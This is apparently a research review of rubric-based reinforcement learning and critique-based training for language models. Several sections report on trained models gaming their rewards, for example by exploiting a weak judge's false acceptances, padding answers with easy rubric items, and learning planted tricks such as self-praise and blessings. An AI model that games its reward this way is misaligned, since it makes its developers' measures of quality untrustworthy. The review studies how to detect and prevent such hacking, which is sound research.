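A rising rubric reward can mislead because the judge credits answers for criteria they don't meet, or because the rubric omits something important even though the judge applies it correctly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) describes an experiment designed to distinguish these two problems. One judge supplied the training reward, and a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics, so any difference between the two grades must come from the judges.

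They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical questions or 19,800 science questions, with either a weak or a strong training judge. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92 percent of criteria in both fields.

With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's reward leveled off. On the medical questions, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36. HealthBench scores, assigned by a separate model, also rose from 0.214 to 0.293 and then fell to 0.277. With the strong judge, HealthBench scores reached 0.319 and stayed close to it.

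To measure how much of the new reward was undeserved, Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart. Let $N_k$ be 1 if the training judge accepts a criterion that it rejected at the previous checkpoint, and let $J_k$ be 1 if all three panel members reject it. The exploitation rate is

$$\frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k},$$

with the sums running over every criterion of every test question. If newly accepted criteria are worth 10 points and the panel unanimously rejects 4 points' worth, the rate is 40 percent.

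| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39% rising to 65% | 63% rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge in the same way, and their rates also rose by about 25 points on the medical questions.

The rate could rise without exploitation, because once a policy stops improving, the judge's random mistakes make up a larger share of what it newly accepts. The widening gap between the two rewards and the drop on HealthBench are therefore better evidence of exploitation than the rate alone. The strong judge's rate may also include some legitimate disagreement with the panel. When medical experts graded a separate set of answers, GPT-OSS-120B matched their verdicts about as well as the panel members did, scoring 80.2 on a 100-point accuracy measure, compared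 with 79.7 to 80.9 for the panel members.

The 53,447 wrongly accepted criteria fell into three groups. In 36 percent of cases, the answer met only part of a multi-part criterion. In 35 percent, the judge inferred something the answer never stated. In the other 29 percent, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic, as if "keep an eye on a young baby" counted as advice to seek urgent care. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

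### Gaps in the rubric

A better judge removed much of this exploitation but did not make the answers better overall. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with the strong judge and compared its answers with those of the untrained model. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts. When the same three judges worked without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent. Their average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

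| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly reward answers for what they include. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2 percent of the weight went to the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Only 8.6 percent went to being correct or to leaving out something undesirable. After training, answers met 42.5 percent of the presence criteria, up from 27.6 percent, but the share of correctness and omission criteria they met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. Answers also grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more false claims. The imbalance is hard to avoid because a rubric can list the facts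 that belong in an answer but not every falsehood a model might add.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a correlation between this imbalance and the decline in quality, but they didn't train on a rebalanced rubric to test whether one caused the other. They also ran each configuration only once. The judges without the rubric were told to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer, which is sensible for medicine but favors the untrained model.

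When the researchers repeated the comparison on HealthBench, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points instead of 1.02. HealthBench puts 22.5 percent of its weight on errors and undesirable content, so the mismatch should be smaller there. The result is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it.

### Criteria that make up for each other

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes part of the same problem to adding up the criterion scores. In a weighted sum, the points for meeting a criterion don't depend on how hard it is to meet. A model can easily include a reminder to feed the baby, but recognizing an emergency takes clinical reasoning that it may not reliably have. A policy can therefore make up the points it loses on the important decision by adding easy advice.

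The researchers showed that this incentive exists before any training. They edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

They then trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO, keeping the criteria and the optimizer fixed and changing only what the judge scored as one item. They gave each model two scores. Coverage is the model's HealthBench score on the criteria written for each question, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is its score on criteria that physicians agreed on and that training never used, such as whether an emergency referral is clear or buried in text.

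| What counts as one scored item | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Each criterion | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| A group of criteria, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| The whole list, one rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| A group of criteria, rewritten | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Training on separately scored criteria raised coverage by 5.5 points but cut appropriateness by more than half. When asked about a baby with a fever, the model wrote a response of nearly 11,000 characters that failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

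Grouping changes the incentive because a group earns credit only if the answer meets every criterion in it:

$$\tilde g_k = \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i, \qquad \tilde R = \frac{\sum_k \tilde w_k\, \tilde g_k}{\sum_k \tilde w_k}.$$

$I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$, $q_i$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $i$, and $\tilde w_k$ is the group's total weight. In the fever example, the urgent care and aspirin criteria could form a safety group with weight 1.8, and the temperature and feeding criteria could form a home-care group with weight 1.0. Answer A still scores 0.64, but B now fails the safety group, so its score drops to 0.36.

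If the model meets each criterion independently of the others, the benefit of improving on one is its group's share of the total weight multiplied by the chance that the answer meets every other criterion in the group. If the model avoids aspirin 95 percent of the time but mentions feeding only 20 percent of the time, the benefit of learning to recommend urgent care rises from 0.36 under the plain sum to 0.61, while the benefit of learning to explain temperature-taking falls from 0.25 to 0.07.

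The rewritten groups in the table's last row come from ProRubric. Before training, a model sorts each rubric into two to five groups that follow the stages of a clinical decision and turns each group into one description. Every description ends by naming a failure, such as delaying urgent care, that voids the group no matter what else the answer contains. This penalizes harmful additions that the original criteria did not cover. Adding a needless, risky test to an answer left the ordinary rubric reward almost unchanged but lowered the ProRubric reward by 5.8 points.

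Tests of the obvious alternative explanations found little support for them. Halving the response limit made answers 42 percent shorter, but appropriateness reached only 27.1, and changing the weights brought it to only 25.3. A stronger drift penalty restored appropriateness only by stopping the model from learning. A judge from another model family ranked the methods in almost the same order.

As in the results of Gunjal and colleagues, scoring each criterion separately was the worst choice. One rating for the whole list worked as well as the rewritten groups. Merging a rubric into one all-or-nothing item still gave an appropriateness of 36.9, but coverage fell to 33.5. About two-thirds of the answer groups also received identical rewards, which gives GRPO no training signal.

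Aggregation still accounts for less than half of the damage, since the best of these rewards recovered about 11 of the 28 lost points. Credit from different groups still adds up, so longer answers still earn more, and the ProRubric model wrote about 9,800 characters per answer, up from 3,000 before training. Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation, that rubrics contain too few penalties, could account for much of the rest. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also compared the rubric rewards with simple imitation. A model trained to imitate good answers from the same rubric dataset scored 66.3 on appropriateness, with about the same coverage as ProRubric.

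Scoring criteria separately lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. In science, giving the whole list one rating and grouping the criteria in their original wording each recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5. The wording of the groups seems to matter more in science because its criteria often require a full derivation, which a model can't fake by naming the topic.

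### Gates, dependencies and omitted criteria

A rubric can use its essential criteria as a gate, much as trust-anchored gating uses correctness. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, multiply the weighted sum by a mask $m$:

$$\tilde r = m \sum_k w_k\, s_k,$$

where $s_k$ is the score on criterion $k$, from 0 to 1. The mask is 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria earn only partial credit. Otherwise it is 1. Answer B in the fever example would get nothing. No test run is needed to choose the gate, because the rubric already labels the essential criteria.

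Yu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model that reads images and text. They compared their method with ordinary training on whether the final answer is correct, using three training datasets. Their method raised the average score on 15 benchmarks from 76.4 to 77.7 with the first dataset, from 76.4 to 78.1 with the second, and from 77.4 to 78.2 with the third.

These gains are small, and they come from the whole method, so they are little evidence of what the gate would do alone. Besides using the gate, Yu and colleagues had a program check every criterion that could be checked that way. A language model first extracted the relevant value from the answer, and it wasn't shown the correct value in case it copied that instead. They also spread out scores that were bunched together within a group of answers.

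Criteria can also depend on each other in more specific ways. For example, the right dose of a drug shouldn't earn credit if the answer recommends the wrong drug. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes work by Lv and colleagues (2026), who call this false credit propagation. They represent the rubric as a graph that marks which criteria are prerequisites for others, and suppress credit when a prerequisite is unmet. This is more precise than grouping, but someone has to annotate the relations.

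Rubric Dropout (Yang et al., 2026) aims to curb reward hacking by omitting criteria at random during training, so that no particular criterion is certain to be checked. However, if the criteria have equal weights and the trainer always omits the same number of them, the average reward for an answer doesn't change, and neither does the expected update under a plain policy gradient. Any benefit would then have to come from the added noise or from the way GRPO normalizes rewards within a group. Dropout also can't introduce a penalty that the rubric never contained.

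### Equal weights with unequal influence

A judge doesn't have to answer yes or no. It can report its confidence, for example as the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no." Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, show that criteria with equal weights then have unequal influence. They define the reward gain of criterion $k$ as the difference between its average score $D_k$ for answers that truly meet it and for answers that don't:

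$$\Delta_k = \mathbb{E}[D_k \mid \text{met}] - \mathbb{E}[D_k \mid \text{not met}].$$

If one criterion has a gain of 20 and another a gain of 5, meeting the first adds four times as much to the reward. Such differences are common, since gains averaged 22 with a standard deviation of about 9 when Mistral-7B was the judge.

Rescaling every criterion to the same gain, the natural fix, made the rankings worse when Fan and colleagues tried it using the true labels, which a trainer wouldn't normally have. The share of answer groups that the reward ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3 to 70.3 percent on a dataset called PointRubric and from 14.9 to 12.4 percent on another.

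One reason is that rescaling also magnifies noise. Suppose the scores on both criteria vary randomly with a standard deviation of 4. After division by the gains, the noise is 0.2 on the criterion that the judge could assess confidently and 0.8 on the other, so the less reliable judgment now contributes more noise. GDPO also divides each channel by its own number, so it could have a similar weakness when a channel's spread is mostly noise.

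Fan and colleagues split the difference in reward between two answers into three exact parts:

$$R_i - R_j = B_{ij} + G_{ij} + E_{ij}.$$

$B_{ij}$ is the difference that would remain if all gains were equal, $G_{ij}$ is the effect of their inequality, and $E_{ij}$ is noise. Unequal gains help when the better answer meets the high-gain criteria. The reward ranked 99.0 percent of pairs correctly when $G_{ij}$ favored the better answer, and 86.4 percent when it favored the worse one.

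For each group of answers, the solution estimates a typical low score and a typical high score, then clips scores outside that range. This prevents any single criterion from dominating the total and leaves moderate differences unchanged. Among the methods compared, it ranked answers best and gave the best result on WritingBench when used as the reward in GRPO.

Fan and colleagues count one answer as better than another if it meets more criteria, so their ranking tests measure how faithfully a reward adds up a rubric, not whether the rubric should be added up. In these tests, converting the judge's confidence into yes-or-no verdicts cut the PointRubric figure from 75.3 to 31.4 percent, largely because so many answers then tied.

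### Evidence that rubric training transfers

The results so far mostly concern what goes wrong, but *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) reports improvement on tasks far from the training data. A language model turned scientific and technical documents into about 100,000 questions, each with a source passage and a rubric of 5 to 10 weighted criteria. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered the questions without seeing the passages. The judge, which did see them, could give partial credit on every criterion.

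On new questions of the same kind, the model's rubric score rose from 26.1 to 71.7 percent. A version that had only learned to imitate answers from the same documents reached 41.8 percent. The rubric-trained model also improved on four sets of questions that did not come from the documents:

| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school math) | 84.5 | 85.4 |
| MATH (competition math) | 50.1 | 52.9 |
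| GPQA Main (science) | 25.2 | 33.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 24.2 | 32.3 |

Both models had the same prompts, settings and scoring script, and the researchers chose the checkpoint by its rubric score, not its benchmark results. The model can't have gained by memorizing benchmark answers from its training questions. The gain is modest evidence that rubric training can teach something general.

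Bhattarai and colleagues' results are much weaker evidence for the value of separate criteria. They didn't train a comparison model on one overall score from the same judge, and they didn't run the imitation-trained model on the four benchmarks. All the results come from one training run. The two GPQA sets overlap, and the untrained model did no better than guessing on their four-option questions, so part of the gain could come from handling the question format better.

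Bhattarai and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect separate scores to help. If the judge's errors on different criteria are independent and each has variance $\tau^2$, the variance of the total is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{M_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_k w_k\big)^2}{\sum_k w_k^2}.$$

For the four weights in the fever example, $M_{\text{eff}}$ is about 3.5, so random error has less than a third as much variance in the total as in one verdict. But a policy exploits recurring errors rather than random ones, and recurring errors, such as accepting a mention of the topic in place of the required claim, don't average out across criteria.

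### Finding exploitation in the training records

Even if a rubric's verdicts don't protect the reward, they might help developers notice when training goes wrong. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a testbed for detection methods in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B on an ordinary rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer contained a planted trick. The tricks were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed format. The researchers recorded the ordinary score and the bonus separately, so they could tell when the model began to pursue the bonus.

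Each trick was tested on instruction-following tasks and on health questions, and the model learned to exploit it in six of the eight runs. On health questions, blessings took hold at about step 68 and self-praise at about step 460. Tricks that already tended to appear in good answers spread sooner, because training on the ordinary score reinforced them too. Training without a planted bonus raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

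Wang and colleagues then tested whether AI agents could use the training logs to find where the hacking started. The agents could read the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the separate bonus. The best agent compared early and late answers, formed a guess about the trick, measured how often it occurred, and narrowed down when it began to rise sharply. Its estimates were off by 20 steps on average, compared with 33 to 70 steps for general-purpose coding agents. Simpler monitors that looked at each step separately missed three of the six cases. All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison doesn't measure false alarms.

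None of these detectors received the judge's verdicts on individual criteria. The experiment therefore shows that hacking can be found without those verdicts, but not whether they would have made it easier to find.

Mahmoud and colleagues provide the best evidence that separate verdicts help, at least with diagnosis. They compared the training judge's verdicts with those of a panel of stronger judges, one criterion at a time. Unlike total scores, this comparison showed which criteria the training judge had wrongly accepted and what kind of mistake it had made. Without the panel, the training judge's records would have shown only that answers were meeting more and more criteria. The panel's total reward alone was enough to reveal that something was wrong.

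Their other warning sign needs no verdicts at all. They had the policy write answers $o$ with the rubric $C$ in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers were without it:

$$\Delta = \text{average per token of } \big[\log \pi_\theta(o \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(o \mid x, C)\big].$$

A value close to zero means that the policy already writes much as it would if it could see the rubric. Across the checkpoints of each run, this measure correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak judge, it peaked within 100 steps of when the panel's reward did and then stalled or fell, while the training reward ended at or near its highest value. A developer could have used the measure to stop training at about the right time.

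Finding the problem also doesn't prevent it. In the runs with the weak judge, the trainer had a verdict on every criterion at every step, but the policy still exploited the judge's mistakes because GRPO used those verdicts only to compute a total.

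## Written critiques compared with scores

A written critique can explain a mistake and suggest a fix, which a rubric's verdicts can't do. Most of the experiments below also give the trainer a score, so they test what critiques add to scores.

### When a hint replaces thousands of guesses

In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026) study a learner that repeatedly picks an action and receives text feedback. Each action also earns a reward that the learner never sees. The learner starts with a set of hypotheses, each a complete description of the task that determines every action's reward, and discards those that the text contradicts.

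The paper's main example is a chain of reasoning steps, but a combination lock works the same way. Each dial has ten digits, and only the right combination earns a reward. The table gives the maximum number of tries a careful learner could need, including the one that opens the lock.

| Feedback after a wrong try | Four dials | Eight dials |
|---|---|---|
| "Wrong" | 10,000 | 100,000,000 |
| Position of the first wrong digit | 37 | 73 |
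| That position and the right digit | 5 | 9 |
| The whole combination | 2 | 2 |

If the learner receives only a reward, the number of tries it needs grows exponentially with the number of dials. Telling it where the first mistake is lets it solve one dial at a time, so each extra dial adds at most nine tries.

Xu and colleagues measure this difficulty with the transfer eluder dimension, which is roughly the number of times the rewards can still surprise a learner that has taken all earlier feedback into account. It is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which every action is new in the following sense. An action $a$ is new after $a_1,\dots,a_n$ if two hypotheses, $\eta$ and $\eta'$, satisfy

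$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{o\sim f_{\eta'}(a_i)}[\ell(a_i,o,\eta)]-\ell^{\min}_{\eta'}(a_i)\Big)\le\epsilon^2 \quad\text{but}\quad |r_\eta(a)-r_{\eta'}(a)|>\epsilon.$$

Here $f_{\eta'}(a_i)$ is the distribution of feedback if $\eta'$ is true, $\ell(a_i,o,\eta)$ measures how badly $\eta$ fits the feedback $o$, $\ell^{\min}_{\eta'}$ is the lowest expected misfit of any hypothesis, and $r_\eta$ is the reward under $\eta$. In words, both hypotheses fit the feedback so far but disagree about the reward for $a$. Xu and colleagues prove that if differences in reward always show up in the feedback, this dimension is no larger than the matching one for learning from rewards alone, once the misfit is suitably scaled.

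The result assumes that the learner's set of hypotheses includes the true one, and that the learner can work out the rewards under each hypothesis and judge whether a piece of text fits it. It also assumes that the feedback is unbiased, meaning that on average no hypothesis fits it better than the true one. Random errors are allowed because they average out, but if the lock's hint always named the dial after the wrong one, the learner would discard the right combination.

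The theory also concerns the information in feedback, whether or not it is expressed in words. A score equal to the number of correct digits before the first mistake would let the learner open the lock just as fast as being told the position of the first wrong digit. A neural network trained by gradient descent also doesn't eliminate hypotheses the way this ideal learner does. In their experiments, Xu and colleagues prompted a language model to play Battleship and Minesweeper but did not train it.

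### Critiques in training but not in use

Most users want a good first answer and won't write a critique to get a better second one. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, therefore used critiques only during training. The model answers a prompt $x$ with $y_0$, a larger model writes a critique $c$, and the first model writes a revised answer $y_1$ after reading it. Simply rewarding both answers mostly teaches the model to use critiques, so the researchers tried two ways of improving the first answer.

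The first is a form of self-distillation. It trains the model to give the revised answer straight away, using the update

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R(y_1)-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)\big].$$

The model sees the critique when it writes the revision $y_1$, but $\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)$ is the probability of $y_1$ given a prompt without the critique. The baseline $b$ is the average reward of the first answers. Suppose right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, and one of four first answers is right, as are all four revisions. Each revision then has an advantage of +0.75 over the baseline of 0.25, whereas comparing the revisions with each other, as GRPO would, gives each an advantage of zero.

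The second method trains the model to predict the critique. It adds the loss $-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(c\mid x,y)$, weighted by $\lambda$, to ordinary training. This loss never shows the model a better answer, but it may help the model learn features that distinguish different kinds of mistakes. It also provides a training signal from every failed attempt. On Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle about people who always lie or always tell the truth, the untrained model succeeded about once in 17 attempts, so useful rewards were rare at first.

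The learner was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. All of these results are for first answers, without a critique. "GRPO, two attempts" trains on the reward for both answers and shows the model the critique between them.

| Test | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO, two attempts | Self-distillation | Critique prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 0.058 | 0.373 | 0.352 | 0.802 | 0.880 |
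| Binary Matrix | 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.950 | 0.976 | 0.978 |
| Shortest Path | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.384 | 0.830 | 0.905 |
| MATH500 | 0.376 | 0.526 | 0.523 | 0.548 | 0.567 |
| LitBench (stories, 1–10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench (1–10) | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

The gains are very large on two of the puzzles and small on math. On Binary Matrix, another puzzle, training on two attempts without either new method produced almost all of the gain.

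WritingBench is the best test of generalization here because the models had trained only on stories, while it includes other kinds of writing, and because its judge, GPT-4.1-mini, was not the model that wrote the critiques. Compared with two-attempt GRPO, self-distillation scored 0.42 points higher and critique prediction scored 0.10 higher. This is modest evidence that what the model learned from critiques carries over to related tasks.

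The content of the critiques matters. To check whether the second attempt alone explained their benefit, Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the previous answer was correct. The model still got its second attempt, but self-distillation did worse on both Knights and Knaves and MATH500.

It is less clear why the written critiques matter. The critic was a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, about 30 times the size of the learner, and its critiques could include a missing step or even the solution. In the lock example, giving the solution would be like reading out the combination instead of pointing to a wrong digit. The correct-or-incorrect control removes both the critic's knowledge and its explanations, so it can't show which one helped. Testing that would require a critic no stronger than the learner, or a comparison with a model trained on the critic's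 own solutions.

*Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) comes close to the second comparison. It describes agents that learned to predict an expert model's critiques of their mistakes. In every pairing of agent and environment, training on the critiques worked better than training on the expert's corrected actions. This suggests that critiques do more than indirectly supply the right action, though they may still convey the expert's reasons for choosing it.

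### Does the critic have to know more than the learner?

The first comparison, with a critic no stronger than the learner, appears in Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*. They began with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning. It failed all four attempts on 29 percent of its training questions. When told only that its answer was incorrect, it corrected its answers to 7.1 percent of these questions. Adding the correct final answer did not help (6.9 percent), but a step-by-step critique raised the share to 55.4 percent.

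The Critique-GRPO training method uses critiques when every sampled answer to a question is wrong. The model then revises its answers, and some of the revisions, preferably correct ones, join the original group. The average reward of the combined group serves as the baseline. Training also gives extra weight to tokens in the revised answers that the model would have been unlikely to write by itself. The critiques affect only which answers the model trains on.

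This table gives separate averages for five math benchmarks and for three that cover science and general knowledge. The score-only baseline is a version of GRPO that, like Critique-GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

| Feedback | Qwen2.5-7B, math | Qwen2.5-7B, other | Qwen3-8B, math | Qwen3-8B, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 41.3 | 44.9 | 68.3 | 58.0 |
| Score and "incorrect" | 44.3 | 45.2 | 70.1 | 59.3 |
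| Score, "incorrect" and the right answer | 44.9 | 45.9 | 70.6 | 59.1 |
| Score and step-by-step critique | 47.9 | 45.7 | 73.5 | 59.5 |

In math, which the models had trained on, explaining the mistake improved results by about 3.5 points more than the word "incorrect" alone. In the other subjects it added 0.5 points or less, so the explanations hardly improved generalization. The math averages also depend heavily on AMC23, a small contest set, where the Qwen2.5 model's result rose from 40.0 when trained with scores alone to 62.5 when trained with step-by-step critiques.

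In an ablation on the same model, adding critiques and one random revision to the score-only baseline raised the overall average only from 42.7 to 43.3. Choosing better revisions then raised it to 44.0, and giving extra weight to unlikely tokens raised it to 47.1. The weighting may depend on good revisions, so these gains don't isolate how much each part contributes.

The critic didn't need to know more than the model being trained. Across all eight benchmarks, the Qwen2.5 model averaged 47.1 with GPT-4o as the critic, 46.8 with a 405-billion-parameter Llama critic, and 48.0 with a 7-billion-parameter model trained to write critiques. Qwen3-8B averaged 68.1 when it critiqued itself and 68.3 with the standard step-by-step critiques. These results make it less likely that critiques work only by passing on a stronger model's knowledge. They don't establish the same for Song and colleagues' method,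 which is different and produced its largest gains on puzzles.

*Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) reports that using reinforcement learning to train a model only as a critic also improved its own answers considerably, though much less than training it to answer did. Training both skills together gave the best results.

### Other attempts as feedback

An independent test of Critique-GRPO was less favorable. In *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Huang, Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on math with short critiques that included the right answer. Critique-GRPO averaged 57.0 percent across three contests, compared with 57.2 percent for GRPO. On open-ended requests, where the same judge supplied rewards for both methods, Critique-GRPO averaged 66.96 and GRPO averaged 66.97. An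 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained 1 point from Critique-GRPO on those requests.

The GOLF method gives the model all its failed attempts at a question and the critiques of them, then prompts it for a better answer. If the group's average reward is very low, one successful revision replaces a failed answer in the group. GOLF also trains the model to revise. With Qwen3-8B, GOLF averaged 60.3 percent in the math contests and 69.3 on the open-ended requests. On programming problems it scored 47.7 percent, compared with 44.1 for GRPO and 47.5 for SDPO, a self-distillation method.

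The failed attempts may be as useful as the critiques. Removing the critiques lowered performance by 18.9 percent on open-ended tasks and 4.9 percent on math. Removing the failed attempts lowered it by 12.2 percent on open-ended tasks and 6.6 percent on math. In math, the model gained slightly more from comparing its own failures, which doesn't require a critic, than from the critiques.

Huang and colleagues also report that GOLF learned about 2.2 times as fast as training on scores alone, measured in training steps. But GOLF samples a second group of answers, the revisions, for every prompt. If the two groups are the same size, each step generates twice as many answers, so GOLF needs only slightly fewer answers in total to reach the same performance.

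### Training on words without a reward

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards*, removed the reward from the update. Each training example places the feedback before the prompt, and the model, called a feedback-conditional policy, learns to predict the answer that received that feedback. After training, the user or developer puts favorable feedback, such as "correct and clear," before a new prompt to elicit that kind of answer.

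If training works perfectly, the probability of an answer $y$ given favorable feedback $c^+$ is

$$\pi(y\mid x,c^+)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\;p(c^+\mid x,y),$$

where $p(c^+\mid x,y)$ is the chance that the answer would receive that feedback. Suppose the original model gives three answers with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent, and their chances of being called correct and clear are 10, 20 and 90 percent. Conditioning on that remark changes the probabilities to about 29, 29 and 43 percent. To improve further, the model writes new answers under favorable feedback, receives fresh feedback on them, and trains again.

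The comparison with GRPO is unusually well matched because GPT-5-nano wrote the feedback and assigned the scores in the same response. The feedback-conditional policy averaged 38.7 percent on five math benchmarks, and GRPO averaged 38.4 percent. On instruction following, which neither had trained on, they scored 39.0 and 38.5 percent. Written feedback therefore worked about as well as scores, but not clearly better. The method still relied partly on scores, because the researchers used them to pick out the favorable feedback.

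The model had clearly learned what the words meant, since it got 68.5 percent right on MATH500 after favorable feedback and 17.1 percent after feedback calling the answer incoherent. The feedback didn't have to sound expert to help. In a smaller setup, casual remarks styled as an ordinary user's gave an average of 32.8 percent, compared with 35.3 percent for a professional style and 27.0 percent for the untrained model.

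This is also the only one of these training studies with evidence about reward hacking. During training, GPT-5-nano scored GRPO's answers higher than those of the feedback-conditional policy, although the two were about equally accurate. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that their method avoids reward hacking. But GRPO's accuracy didn't fall, and its answers may have scored higher because they were clearer. The study has no gold score for qualities other than accuracy, so the gap only suggests reward hacking.

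Training with their method also became unstable when the favorable feedback included praise for being concise. The model wrote shorter answers, the judge labeled them concise, and training on the answers paired with that feedback made the next ones even shorter. Removing feedback about length solved the problem. Written feedback can therefore reinforce a shortcut, just as a reward for brevity can.

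The other studies mostly measure accuracy, judged quality and speed of learning. Huang and colleagues trained models on open-ended requests with one judge and tested them with another, which could have exposed reward hacking. But they report each method's best performance, so their results wouldn't show a later decline.

### The same labels as numbers, categories and sentences

In *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) varied the form of the feedback but kept its source the same. They used a few expert demonstrations and many flawed ones to train policies for eight simulated tasks, such as parking a car and closing a box with a robot arm. A program labeled every action with a short text about progress on the task, the quality of the action, and how to correct the movement.

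A small language model, $\mu$, learned to predict the label $l$ from the situation $s$ and the action. The policy then trained to imitate the expert, with an added penalty for choosing an action $\hat a$ that made the expert's label less likely than the expert's own action $a^E$ did:

$$\Big[\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\mu(l\mid s,\hat a)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\mu(l\mid s,a^E)\big]\Big]_+.$$

The brackets with a plus sign turn negative values into zero, so the penalty vanishes once the policy matches the expert by this measure.

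For comparison, Yang and colleagues reduced the same labels to a single number, or to three categories for progress, quality and movement, and trained with similar penalties. These are average success rates over the eight tasks:

| Form of the label | Simple network | Diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|
| One number | 73.3% | 78.0% |
| Three categories | 74.2% | 79.3% |
| Text | 79.2% | 82.6% |

A diffusion policy produces an action by starting with a random one and gradually removing noise. With both kinds of policy, splitting the number into three categories added only about 1 point, and using text added another 3 to 5. Yang and colleagues say the categories encode the same information as the text, so the text may help because a pretrained language model can relate similar descriptions to each other.

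The results behind these averages varied a lot by task. More than half of the simple network's gain from text over categories came from one task, hammering a nail, and categories did better on parking and closing the box. The experiment still supports using text over one number, and the difference can't be explained by a larger critic. It is less certain how far this applies to language models, since the labels came from a program with hand-written rules for each task.

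Results on the box task suggest that a critique's advice on movement matters more than its judgment of the action's quality, which is the part most like a score. The simple network's success rate was 80.4 percent with the full critique, 79.6 percent without the judgment, and 65.6 percent without the advice.

### Wrong critiques

Yang and colleagues also tested faulty feedback on the box task. When they shuffled the labels among actions, the simple network's success rate fell from 80.4 to 55.6 percent, about the same as imitation without labels (54.8 percent). Labels written by OpenAI's o4-mini did no better, at 55.2 percent. These labels matched the program's on 52 percent of judgments about progress, 46 percent about quality and only 19 percent about movement.

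The shuffled critiques removed the benefit but did little harm, probably in part because a label with no connection to the action can't favor one action over another. A critic that is wrong in a consistent direction would be a harder test, and the theory of Xu and colleagues rules out that case. Critique-GRPO has a partial safeguard because it scores the revised answers. In the test on failed questions, Zhang and colleagues counted only 60 percent of the step-by-step critiques as valid, but the critiques still led to many correct revisions.

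Scores can also be wrong in a consistent direction. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes training that, for some questions, rewarded the model's most common wrong answer instead of the right one. Qwen models still improved on new questions when almost all the rewards were corrupted, while Llama models earned high rewards but generalized worse. An improvement in a Qwen model is therefore weak evidence that its feedback was accurate. Most of the Critique-GRPO results come from Qwen models, though a 3-billion-parameter Llama model also improved, from 24.8 with GRPO to 29.9 with Critique-GRPO.

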